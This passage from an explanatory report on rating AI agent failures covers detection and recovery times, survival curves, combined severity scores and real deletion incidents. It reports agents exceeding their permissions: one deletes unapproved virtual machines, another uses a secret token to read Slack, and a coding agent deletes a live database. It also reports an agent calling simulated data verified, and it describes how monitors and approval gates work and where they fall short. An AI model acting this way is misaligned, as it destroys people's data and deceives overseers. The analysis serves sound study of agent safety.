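$$\text{time to detect} = t_d - t_f \qquad \text{time to recover} = t_r - t_d$$

Here t<sub>f</sub> is when the failure starts, t<sub>d</sub> is when someone detects it and t<sub>r</sub> is when the system recovers. Separating time to detect from time to recover works if a company reports both. If an agent's error goes unnoticed for ten days and staff then fix it in an hour, the time to recover is one hour, but the error has affected customers for 241 hours.

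Deciding when to stop measuring causes just as much trouble. Boise State University's *Average Time to Resolve Incident* runs until the customer confirms the fix, which is often no sooner than the next day. Other measurements end too soon. APMdigest, a trade site, gives the example of operators who run the wrong job, restart the right one and claim a three-minute repair, although making the database consistent again often takes much longer.

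A supplier can also recover well before its customers do. Bayyavarapu (2026), in *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems*, describes how the software company HubSpot put scheduled e-mails, reports and data imports into a backup queue during an Amazon Web Services (AWS) disruption in October 2025. AWS announced that service was back at 3:50 p.m., but HubSpot did not clear its backlog until 9:11 p.m., partly because of a fault in how it replayed the queued tasks. Bayyavarapu therefore treats customer impact time as a separate measure.

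Measuring recovery time up to the last repair gives an erratic figure. Dobson and Ekisheva (2022), in *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?*, analysed 352 events in which at least ten parts of the North American power grid failed. Repairs slowed sharply towards the end of an event, and some took up to a year. The last repair may also make little difference to customers, because grids have spare capacity. Dobson and Ekisheva recommend measuring the time until 95% of the failed parts are back in service, which varies less.

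Suppose the tea shop had refunded 266 of the 280 customers with lost orders by Tuesday at 17:00. Recovery would then have taken 32 hours for 95% of those customers and 99 hours for all of them. The record should include both times, because customers are less interchangeable than power lines, and the hotel could easily be among the last 5%.

### Errors that nobody notices

Staff will almost certainly notice an empty order screen, but they may not notice a wrong address until a parcel goes astray. Suppose again that the tea shop keeps seven nightly copies, made at midnight, but its agent tries to correct the addresses of 200 different customers at 09:00 every morning and gets them all wrong.

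| Someone notices after | Wrong addresses | Correct version still in a backup | Correct version gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 days | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 20 days | 4,000 | 1,200 | 2,800 |

For the first six days, the delay increases the number of customers affected and makes the repair harder. Loading a whole older copy would also erase newer orders, so staff have to take only the addresses from it and then check whether any of those customers has moved since. From the seventh day, the shop also permanently loses 200 addresses for each further day of delay, because each new copy replaces the oldest one.

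The detection delay therefore needs its own line in a rating, next to the age of the oldest backup.

Agents do not reliably notice such errors themselves. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports tests of agents whose tools failed in different ways. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned corrupted data without warning. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked, so some of that 58.8% probably reflects general suspicion.

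The delay can also put the original mistake out of the agent's view. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a median of 17 steps between the root cause of an error and when it became evident, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents in its tests could see about the last 20 screenshots, so if an agent needs a few more steps to work out what the symptom means, it can no longer see the screenshot of the mistake.

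*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied one agent system and found that detecting silent errors took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. People found about 70% of the errors by reading what the agent produced. Automated tests caught almost none, partly because an error that a test catches early never becomes a silent failure. The ratio of detection time to repair time could be quite different in other systems.

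The detection clock should run until someone who can act has understood the problem, because agents can notice a warning and not act on it. Any earlier ignored warning should be noted separately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 68 agent runs, 72% of those it examined, in which evidence of the mistake appeared before its visible symptom. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of these runs, and in 19 others they acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In the whole study, 34 runs included some response to the error, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses removed the bad state completely, and four removed part of it.

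### Comparing a recovery with its objective

A rater can compare the recorded times with the organisation's recovery objectives. Suppose the tea shop had set an objective of one hour for both recovery time and data loss.

| | Objective | What happened | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the shop reopened | 1 hour | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| Work lost before the failure | 1 hour's | 9 hours' | 8 hours |

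The second overrun was predictable, because a shop that copies its data once a night can't guarantee losing no more than an hour's work. The first was harder to foresee without a recovery drill.

A silent error also affects whether backups are recent enough. Hourly backups meet a one-hour recovery point objective if a deletion is noticed immediately. But if an error has been spreading unnoticed for five days, the latest clean backup is five days old.

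A single recovery time objective for every kind of failure is usually too crude. *Diviner* (2026) covers several thousand incidents in recommendation and ranking systems, and the median time to mitigate them varied more than tenfold by cause. Staff could end some by reverting a change, while others required repairing data or retraining a model. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* advises companies that run agents to set a recovery time objective for each failure scenario and compare actual times with it. It also recommends quarterly exercises in which engineers deliberately cause failures outside the live system.

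GitLab aims to mitigate more than 80% of incidents in its two most serious classes within 30 minutes, and to reduce the number that take over an hour towards zero.

Meeting a recovery time objective is weak evidence that a failure was mild, because the organisation chose the objective. The bicycle shop could have set a one-hour limit for taking new orders again and met it easily, even though it had lost every old order. A rater should check whether the limit reflects what customers can tolerate before using it to judge severity.

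### Why the mean misleads

Suppose a company's agents cause ten failures in a year. It recovers from eight of them, after 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6, 13 and 30 hours, and never recovers from the other two.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the eight recovered | 7.0 hours |
| Median of the eight recovered | 2.5 hours |
| Median of all ten | 4.5 hours |
| Recovered within a day | 7 of 10 |

The mean is far from typical, since six of the eight recoveries took less time. The 30-hour case accounts for more than half of the total recovery time. If it had taken 300 hours, the mean would have been about 41 hours and neither median would have changed.

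The two permanent losses have no duration, so they can't be included in the mean. Replacing "never" with a large number doesn't solve this, because the mean then depends on the number chosen. The mean of all ten cases is 150 hours if each loss counts as 30 days, and more than 1,750 hours if each counts as a year. Finding the median only requires ranking the cases, so the two losses can go last, and the median lies between 3 and 6 hours.

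Leaving out the losses also means the mean can get worse when the company recovers more databases. If engineers rebuild one of the two lost databases after 200 hours, the company has one permanent loss instead of two, but the mean of its recovered cases rises from 7 hours to 28.

Dobson and Ekisheva favour the geometric mean, which gives long repairs less weight. For these eight times, it is the eighth root of their product, or 2.5 hours. It also has no finite value if one of the recovery times is "never".

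The share of failures recovered within a time limit covers every case, provided that the limit is based on the recovery objective and not chosen after seeing the results. However, it groups the 30-hour recovery with the permanent losses. Reporting "seven within a day, one later, two never" separates them.

The figure GitLab calls MTTR is a median over 30 days, which avoids the problem of outliers, but it counts only incidents that have a resolution time. That is reasonable for websites, which nearly always come back. If a company applied the same rule to destroyed data, its figures would leave out any incident that nobody could resolve.

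### Survival curves for unfinished cases

A survival curve keeps the unrecovered cases and also handles the ones that are still open. It gives, for each time t, the share of incidents from which nobody has yet recovered. *On the Prevalence, Evolution, and Impact of Code Smells* (2024), which uses the method to study how long flaws last in program code, sets out the standard Kaplan–Meier formula:

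$$S(t) = \prod_{i:\, t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Each t<sub>i</sub> is a time at which at least one incident recovers, d<sub>i</sub> is the number that recover then, and n<sub>i</sub> is the number still unrecovered just before. In the example, the recovery at 0.2 hours multiplies the curve by 9/10, the next by 8/9, and so on. The curve is at 0.5 after 3 hours, 0.3 after 13 and 0.2 after 30. It then stays at 0.2, which is the share of failures that nobody could reverse.

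If an eleventh failure happened four hours ago and staff are still working on it, its recovery time is known only to exceed four hours. Statisticians call such a case censored. It counts as unrecovered for its first four hours and then drops out of the calculation. The curve puts the share still unrecovered after a day at 33%. Ignoring the open case would give 30%, treating it as recovered would give 27%, and treating it as a permanent loss would give 36%.

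The method assumes that open cases have the same recovery prospects as other cases that had lasted as long. If staff stop updating a record once a case looks hopeless, the curve will be too optimistic. With ten or eleven incidents, a single case moves the curve by about ten percentage points, so small differences between two such curves mean little.

Researchers can draw separate survival curves for different groups. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) does this for security flaws in software packages, grouped by how many layers of other packages lie between the flaw and the software that inherits it. The mean time to a fix rose from 215 days at the top layer to 2,075 days ten layers down when measured from the flaw's first appearance, but fell from 146 days to 59 when measured within each layer, from its own faulty version to its own fix. A company could group its agents' failures by reversibility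 class in the same way, but it would need to measure every recovery from the same type of event.

### Whether a falling average means faster recovery

Many companies track their mean recovery time to see whether they are improving. In 2021, Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič tested this approach in *Incident Metrics in SRE* using simulations based on real incidents. He concluded that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends.

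The data came from Google and from the public status pages of other companies. Davidovič split the incidents into two halves, shortened every incident in one half and compared the means, then repeated this many times with different splits. The shortened half represented a company that had definitely improved. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, describes repeating the experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies in the VOID, a public database of software incident reports. About a third of the time, the shortened half had the longer mean recovery time.

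The repeat shortened incidents by 10%. According to the security magazine CSO, the VOID team concluded that a 10% cut did not reliably lower the mean at any sample size. Nash is slightly less absolute in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, saying that one company with thousands of incidents came close to the right answer, though still with errors.

A rough calculation supports that. If durations are as spread out as the eight recoveries above, a company needs about 3,000 incidents before a change and 3,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement in the mean. Detecting a halving takes about 85 before and 85 after. These figures come from the textbook formula, which underestimates the number needed when data are skewed. The mean is therefore too imprecise to detect small improvements but might reveal a large one. Few companies will have even 85 serious agent failures to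 count.

The underlying problem is that most incidents are short and a few last much longer. The VOID held almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations when Nash described it in 2022, and durations followed this pattern at company after company. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a post on a blog about software incidents, shows how a long tail can make monthly averages misleading. The blogger drew 25 made-up incidents for each month from a single distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. Over the first year, the monthly averages seemed to show a setback in month three, steady progress until month eight and a collapse in month twelve, even though the process that produced them had not changed.

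Using the median instead of the mean removes some of this noise, but it can hide long recoveries that matter for severity. The median of the ten incidents would still be 4.5 hours if the 30-hour recovery had taken a month. Nash doubts that the median can show improvement either, and recommends studying individual incidents and counting the people and teams each one tied up.

### Long incidents are not always severe

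The VOID team also compared duration with severity in about 7,000 incidents and found no correlation, apart from tiny effects at two companies. Nash mentions a 116-hour incident at the video company Wistia that consisted of updating logs. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) covers 591 incidents that the internet company Cloudflare listed in 2025. Cloudflare classed the longest, which lasted about 18 days, as minor. The longest critical incident lasted 7 hours and 40 minutes.

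This is a good reason not to infer severity from duration alone, though recovery time can still help in rating a single failure. Status-page durations are poor measurements. Nash calls them "fuzzy on both ends", and the Cloudflare post warns that "resolved" may not be the moment customers stopped having trouble. They also don't show which functions were lost. Six hours without an order screen can cost a shop far more than 116 hours of log updates, so a recovery time needs to be read together with the function that was lost and the people who needed it.

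### What agent researchers have timed

The VOID's findings come from ordinary software incidents, and research on agents has mostly measured other intervals. *AIR* (2026), a system that handles incidents while an agent is working, measures how long it takes to check whether an incident has happened, to contain and repair it, and to write a rule to prevent a repeat. The repair typically took about as long as the agent's task. Timing starts when one of the system's existing rules fires, so failures that no rule covers are not timed.

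*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) puts the time an agent takes to recover from a failed tool by asking its model what to do next at 1 to 2.5 seconds. This is the time until the agent resumes correct work, and it does not include the time needed to repair anything the agent has damaged. In some unforeseen combinations of tool failures, a system ran to the end with steps silently missing, and the paper calls its recovery time "effectively infinite".

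Hapuarachchi's study comes closer to real damage, but it graded the outcomes of the 128 user reports, not how long recovery took. It also found that the makers of coding harnesses seldom publish measurements of their own recovery features.

A rater often has to piece the times together from news stories and users' posts, which may give the minute of the deletion but not mention how the repair ended. The rater should neither guess the missing end time nor drop the incident. An incident recorded as "Still unrecovered 30 hours after the deletion, no later report" is a censored case, and a survival curve can use it as it is.

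## Combining the dimensions into one judgement

A rater now has four results: the immediate loss, the reversibility, the blast radius and the recovery time. Most decisions need a single answer, such as which failure an engineering team should fix first or whether an incident is bad enough for a manager to report. The rater can keep the four results side by side, set a minimum rating for certain harms, convert everything into money, or multiply scores. These methods can rank the same failures in different orders.

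Three invented failures show this. Each one costs the company $500 in staff time on the day.

- **A:** An agent wipes a research folder worth $60,000. Eight researchers use the folder, and no backup exists.
- **B:** An agent changes a setting and knocks a service offline for three hours. The service has 40,000 users, and an hour without it costs each of them $0.50 on average. Staff restore everything.
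- **C:** An agent e-mails the contact details of 5,000 customers to strangers.

### Four ratings and no total

| | A: wiped folder | B: outage | C: leaked details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss | $500 and the folder | $500 and the service | $500 and the customers' privacy |
| Reversibility | R4, no copy survives | R3, staff restored the service | R4, nobody can recall the details |
| Realised blast radius | 8 researchers | 40,000 users | 5,000 customers |
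| Recovery time | Never | 3 hours | Never |

In this severity profile, one failure ranks above another only if it is at least as bad on every line and worse on at least one. No pair here meets that test. B reached the most people but was over in three hours. A and C are both permanent. C reached more people than A, but A destroyed something with a known price.

The ranking is often unnecessary. Someone deciding where to add backups, for example, needs only the reversibility line. Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that a single number can't describe an agent's risk. Banks can use one because they set aside capital to absorb losses, but agents have no equivalent. Nagaraj and Lee's measure returns the set of all combinations of safeguards that would make the risk acceptable. For the research folder, that set might include hourly backups as one option and a login that cannot delete as another.

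The drawback is that readers who need a ranking will make one anyway. From this table, one manager could rank A first and another C, each using weights they haven't written down.

### A money total

A rater can add up the harm in money:

$$\text{total} = \text{direct loss} + (\text{cost per user-hour} \times \text{users} \times \text{hours}) + (\text{value damaged} \times \text{share not restored})$$

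The second term combines blast radius with recovery time, and the third covers reversibility.

| | Direct loss | Lost use | Lost value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $0 | $60,000 × 1 = $60,000 | $60,500 |
| B | $500 | $0.50 × 40,000 × 3 = $60,000 | $0 | $60,500 |
| C | $500 | $0 | $0 | $500 |

The third term resembles the way banks calculate the expected loss on a loan. If a bank lends $1 million, the borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting, and the bank would lose 40% of the money in a default, the expected loss is $8,000. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. Reversibility takes the place of the money a bank recovers after a default. Someone rating a past failure can drop the probability, because the failure has already happened.

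A money total reflects partial recovery. If staff find old copies of three quarters of the research folder, A's total drops to $15,500. The total can also be compared with the cost of prevention. A backup service at $2,000 a year would be worth buying if it prevented a loss like A more than once every 30 years.

C shows the formula's main weakness. The leak destroyed nothing the company owned and interrupted no service, so the formula counts only the staff time. The rater can add a price for each person whose details leaked, but then that price determines the ranking, and the company has an obvious reason to choose a low one. At $1 per person, C totals $5,500. At $12 it ties with the other two, and at $50 it reaches $250,500.

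B's total also depends on a guess, the cost per user-hour. It is $30,500 at $0.25 and $120,500 at $1, so a range describes it better than the single figure of $60,500. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* argues more generally for using measured quantities and probability distributions instead of categories.

The formula also gives every user-hour the same weight. B would have the same 120,000 user-hours if it locked ten people out for 500 days. The total would still be $60,500, but each person would lose $6,000 instead of $1.50. Listing the worst-affected person's loss beside the total is therefore still useful.

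### A minimum rating for permanent harm to outsiders

Suppose the company sorts its money totals into five levels. Level 1 is under $1,000, level 2 is under $10,000, level 3 is under $100,000, level 4 is under $1 million, and level 5 is anything higher. A and B are at level 3, and C is at level 1. The company then adds a rule that any irreversible harm to someone outside it is at least level 4. This moves C to level 4, above A and B, without the company having to put a dollar value on a leaked address.

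The rule covers only outsiders because they had no say in the risk. The company chose not to back up its research folder and bears the consequences, whereas the 5,000 customers didn't decide what the agent could read or whom it could e-mail.

The company decides the minimum level as a matter of policy. If it chooses level 3, all three failures tie. The rule also doesn't distinguish between the cases it covers, so a leak of five names and a leak of five million medical records would both start at level 4. The rule has to be limited to failures that cause actual harm, because some irreversible actions, such as sending a stranger the canteen menu, leave nobody worse off.

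In B, staff restored the service, but one of the 40,000 users may have missed a visa deadline during those three hours. That person's loss could be permanent, and under this rule a permanent loss would move the whole incident to level 4.

Nagaraj and Lee argue mathematically for treating permanent harm separately. In their model, a company sets a limit on its worst outcomes and then chooses how much to spend on preventing, detecting and reversing harmful actions. If the harm is irreversible, only prevention can bring the company within the limit, however much it spends on detection and reversal. The proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action before it happens. That is reasonable for a deletion that takes a second, but not for an e-mail that waits for a person's approval.

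### Multiplying scores

Many organisations score each dimension from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. Suppose the company scores reversibility from 1 for R0 to 5 for R4. Blast radius scores 1 for up to ten people, 2 for up to 100, 3 for up to 1,000, 4 for up to 10,000 and 5 for more. Recovery time scores 1 for under an hour, 2 for under a day, 3 for under a week, 4 for a week or more and 5 for no recovery.

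| | Reversibility | Blast radius | Recovery time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |

From most to least severe, the order is C, B, A. But the company could just as well have used 1 for the worst outcome and 5 for the mildest, so that a low product means a severe failure. A would then score 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, B would score 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 and C would score 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. C is still the worst, but A is now worse than B, even though the failures are the same.

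Risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine a rating for how likely something is with a rating for how bad it would be, are known to rank the same risks differently depending on how the scores are assigned. The Society of Petroleum Engineers published a summary of a study of 30 papers, all of which recommended such grids as best practice. The study found no standard for how to use the scores. Some people use higher numbers for greater risk and others do the opposite, and this choice can reverse the ranking.

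The underlying problem is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring how much worse one is than another. A score of 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. In the company's scale, a blast radius of 5 covers both 40,000 people and 40 million. Multiplying the three scores also loses detail, because their 125 possible combinations produce only 30 different products.

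In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical grid combining frequency and severity can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Such a grid can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose it splits probability at 50% and loss at $50. A 51% chance of losing $51 is high on both, so it gets a higher rating than a 49% chance of losing $100, although the average loss is $26 for the first and $49 for the second.

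Cox found that the grids can lead to worse decisions than picking at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Agent failures probably fit that pattern, since slips in reversible work are common and permanent losses are rare. A rater looking at a past failure has no frequency to score, so this problem doesn't arise. But the grids still lose detail, and Cox also points out that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because the categories need subjective interpretation.

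Adding scores avoids the reversal but can let many low-risk tools outweigh one dangerous tool. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which rates agents before they go live, gives each tool a weight. Tools that only read internal data get 0.5, those that read from outside services get 1, reversible writing tools get 2.5, and irreversible ones such as wire transfers get 5. The simplest formula multiplies the agent's impact by its autonomy and adds the weights of all its tools. Under this formula, 50 tools that only read internal data would add 25 points to a search agent's score, while a single wire-transfer tool would add 5 to another agent's. *Recursive Governance* rejects the formula for this reason and limits how much tools can add to the score.

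The weights are still a judgement. Under them, one irreversible tool counts the same as two reversible ones, but a mistaken disclosure can easily do hundreds of times as much harm as a mistaken edit.

| Method | A | B | C | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | R4, 8 people, never | R3, 40,000 people, 3 hours | R4, 5,000 people, never | None |
| Money total | $60,500 | $60,500 | $500 | A and B tie, then C |
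| Money total, $50 per person disclosed | $60,500 | $60,500 | $250,500 | C, then A and B tie |
| Money levels with a minimum of 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | C, then A and B tie |
| Product, 5 is worst | 25 | 40 | 100 | C, B, A |
| Product, 1 is worst | 5 | 8 | 2 | C, A, B |

C ranks last only when the rater leaves out the harm to customers, which was its main effect. A and B swap ranks only because of how the scale is numbered. The most defensible procedure is to record the profile of every failure, apply the minimum rating, and use a money total to rank the failures that the minimum doesn't apply to. The multiplied score adds nothing to these three.

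### Counting the same harm twice

A combined rating can also go wrong by counting one effect more than once. In the multiplied score, A got 5 for reversibility because nobody could restore the folder, and 5 for recovery time because the folder never came back, which is the same fact. If recovery time covered only the researchers' ability to store new work, which they regained within minutes, A's product would drop from 25 to 5.

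Blast radius causes a similar problem. Shang and colleagues rate scale separately, so they treat leaked credentials as equally harmful whether one person or a thousand receive them. A rater who calls C "very harmful" because 5,000 people are on the list, and then multiplies by a score for 5,000 people, counts the length of the list twice.

Money totals are easier to check, but they can still count the same loss twice. If B's $500 direct loss was for refunds to users, and the rater worked out the $0.50 per hour from what users claimed, the refunds are in both terms. In C, a price of $50 per person might include the cost of notifying everyone, which the company may have already entered as staff time.

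An easy check is to imagine that one effect had not happened and see which entries would change. If two scores would change had the folder survived, one of them should be removed. Two entries can still legitimately change together. For example, a longer outage usually reaches more users, so both numbers in B's second term rise, and the money total should rise with them.

When failures that affect more records also cost more per record, multiplying the averages understates the severity. Suppose an agent has two equally common kinds of failure, one affecting ten records at $1 each and the other affecting 1,000 records at $10 each. The average failure costs $5,005. Multiplying the average reach of 505 records by the average cost of $5.50 gives about $2,778, little more than half the true figure. Bankers call a related problem wrong-way risk, where a lender has the most at stake when the borrower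 is most likely to fail, and Nagaraj and Lee apply the idea to agents. The rater should therefore calculate the cost of each failure separately and then take the average.

### Why a permanent loss may deserve extra weight

A and B have the same total financial cost, yet many people would call A worse because the folder is gone for good. Economists have a reason for that view. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions that cannot be undone, such as building on wild land. If the decision-maker will know more later, an irreversible choice gives up the chance to use that knowledge. An ordinary comparison of average gains and losses leaves out the value of keeping that chance, which is called option value.

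Suppose a company could save $1,000 in storage by deleting an old archive. There is a 10% chance that it will later need the archive, and losing it would then cost $8,000. Deleting now is worth $1,000 − 0.1 × $8,000 = $200 on average, so it looks like a good idea.

The company could instead wait a month for an audit that will show whether it needs the archive. If it doesn't, the company deletes the archive and saves $900. If it does, the company keeps it. Waiting is worth 0.9 × $900 = $810 on average, $610 more than deleting now. The calculation uses only averages, so waiting is better even if the company isn't cautious.

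Waiting is better only if the deletion is permanent and the audit provides new information. If the company could restore the archive from a backup for $50, deleting now would be worth $995, so the company should go ahead. If the company learned nothing from the audit, deleting a month later would be worth only $100, so it would have no reason to wait.

An agent that deletes the archive on its own initiative has therefore cost the company $610 as of that day, even though the simple average shows a gain of $200. For A, the extra weight depends on what the $60,000 covers. If it covers only the folder's value to the current project, the rater should add something for later projects that might have used the data. If it already includes those projects, adding a premium for permanence would be double counting again. The premium also changes with time. Once the audit shows that nobody needed the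 archive, the rater can revise the entry to reflect that the deletion was harmless.

The main objection is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose the archive holds customers' old addresses, and there is a 5% chance that someone will steal them during the month. The theft couldn't be undone and would cost $20,000. The expected loss is $1,000, which lowers the value of waiting from $810 to −$190, so deleting now is the better choice.

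The same applies to an agent that pauses for permission. While B's service is down, each hour costs users $20,000, and they can't recover the lost time. If an agent could fix the fault but waits two hours for a manager, the delay causes $40,000 of permanent harm. Permanent harm therefore deserves extra weight whether it comes from acting or waiting. A rater who gives that weight only to harm from the agent's actions will be biased towards inaction.

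### Trading reach against reversibility

GuardedAct, the system that simulates an agent's proposed repairs before allowing them, combines reversibility and blast radius automatically. Cai and colleagues call the result rollback confidence:

$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}} \, (1 - r(a))$$

B(a) is the estimated blast radius of repair *a*, and B<sub>max</sub> is the largest estimate among the repairs proposed for the same incident. r(a) is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily someone can undo that type of action, which Cai and colleagues set using 30 hand-labelled recovery records. GuardedAct carries out the repair if the result is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

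The ratio of the two blast radii can't exceed 1, so the confidence never falls below r. That gives each type of action its own limit.

| Repair | r | Runs without a person if its blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any size |
| Cap the number of requests | 0.45 | 73% of the largest |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% of the largest |
| Drain a server of its work | 0.20 | 50% of the largest |
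| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% of the largest |

A restart whose blast radius is a fifth of the largest among the proposals gets a confidence of 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 and runs at once. But if the restart is the only proposal, its own blast radius is the largest, so the ratio is 1 and the confidence is 0.10. The restart then goes to a person, however small its blast radius is.

The restart of the tea shop's order database had an estimated blast radius of 0.85. On its own, it scores 0.10 and waits for approval. If the model also proposes a reckless repair with a blast radius of 4.25, the restart scores 0.82 and goes ahead, even though it is no safer than before. Cai and colleagues don't report how often this happened in their trials. Dividing by a fixed figure, such as the largest blast radius among the 50 past incidents that GuardedAct uses for its risk labels, would remove the effect.

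The formula also allows a small blast radius to make up for complete irreversibility. An action with r = 0 and a fifth of the largest blast radius scores 0.80. This matters little for GuardedAct, because none of its five types of repair sends data out. But if an office agent used the same formula, an e-mail leaking a customer list to one stranger could pass. That agent would also need the minimum rule, so that any action with r near zero goes to a person.

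In the trials, the share of faults from which the system recovered was 14 to 20 percentage points lower without the gate, because risky repairs went ahead and caused further failures. When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to under 2%, but the share of repairs sent to people rose from 5% to 80% and the recovery rate fell from 94% to 65%. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, though another company would have to find its own.

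### What official and company scales measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 has a metric for recovery after an attack. CERT/CC's *Recovery* lists three values for it, Automatic (the service comes back by itself), User (someone has to intervene) and Irrecoverable. The metric belongs to a supplemental group that doesn't alter the score, according to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Two flaws can therefore both score 7.5 even if a system recovers by itself from an attack on one and never recovers from an attack on the other.

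The Recovery metric is closer to one line in a profile, and it covers only services. B would get the value User. The metric might not capture the wiped folder in A or the leak in C, because the company's services kept running in both cases.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what a tool-using agent did after an attacker tried to misdirect it. Its scale uses reversibility, scope (whether the effect reaches anyone beyond the current user) and privilege (whether the action gives someone lasting access). The scale omits recovery time, and scope doesn't measure how many other people are affected.

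The top level of that scale, L6, requires at least two completed consequential actions of increasing severity in one run, such as copying data out and then deleting it. An agent that did the same two things in the opposite order would not reach L6, although the victim would be just as badly off. L6 therefore partly describes how the agent escalated, which is useful for studying attacks but not for measuring damage.

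OpenAI's monitors sort the behaviour of its coding agents into levels 0 to 4, on a scale that depends on what users would accept. OpenAI (2026) defines level 3 in the GPT-6 Astra system card as misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Examples of level 3 include deleting cloud data without asking, disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, so it depends on the model's aims.

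Under this definition, deleting a cloud folder without approval is level 3 whether or not a backup exists. In one level 3 case, while investigating duplicate notifications, GPT-6 Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Nothing was necessarily lost or broken. Outage B affected 40,000 people, but it might get a lower level if the agent caused it by honestly misjudging a change the user had asked for.

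In a case from the July card for GPT-5.6, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working copies of files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. A reasonable user would object to the substitution whatever was lost, but the size of the loss depends on what was on that machine, which OpenAI does not describe.

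OpenAI uses the levels to compare models, and they suit that purpose. In simulations of 54,218 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra got 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol got 73. That is 53% fewer objectionable actions, but the damage didn't necessarily fall by 53%, because one deletion of a large database could do more damage than the other 33 flagged actions combined.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including any "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". A disruption must be both serious and irreversible to meet this part of the definition. If an AI system blacks out a city for three hours and engineers fully restore power, the blackout doesn't qualify, however many people it affects. It could still count as a serious incident for another reason, such as a death.

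The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what counts as irreversible, with examples that include contaminated soil, the loss of patient records that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and damage to a power substation that would take years to replace. The substation can eventually be replaced, so the draft treats damage as irreversible if recovery takes long enough, though it gives no exact number of years.

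The draft handles permanence differently elsewhere. For harm to property, it is one of several factors, alongside the cost of repair, the effect on people's livelihoods and any knock-on damage. For infringements of fundamental rights, the category a leak like C would most likely fit, the draft calls for reports only of significant interference on a large scale. It does not specify whether 5,000 people would count as large scale.

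The law gives a provider up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, but only two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident. Engineers may still be trying to repair the system when the two days are up. The European Commission advises filing an initial report if it isn't yet clear whether the damage is irreversible. A severity rating made that early should likewise mark reversibility as unknown and state when the assessment was made, and the rater should revisit the rating when the repair ends.

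## Rating five real failures

The three shops had complete records, but for a real failure a rater has to piece the facts together from a founder's post, a supplier's blog and a few news stories, and some facts will be missing. Five deletions that made the news between July 2025 and October 2026 show how much of the procedure a rater can complete with such evidence. In each case, the rater needs to know what the deletion destroyed, what copies survived, who restored what and when, and who was harmed.

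### PocketOS: a database that came back

PocketOS is the best documented of the five, because both the company and its hosting provider, Railway, have described the repair. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Anysphere's coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. The volume held the live database. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the database and all its volume-level backups had gone in nine seconds.

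About 30 hours after the deletion, when Crane was writing, the newest copy that PocketOS could load was three months old, and Railway could not say whether it could recover anything newer. That morning, people had turned up to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane had spent the day helping the businesses rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Businesses that had signed up in the past three months had no account in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

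Railway restored the data on Sunday. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data again, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the data came back "apparently in full". Railway keeps a separate set of disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard.

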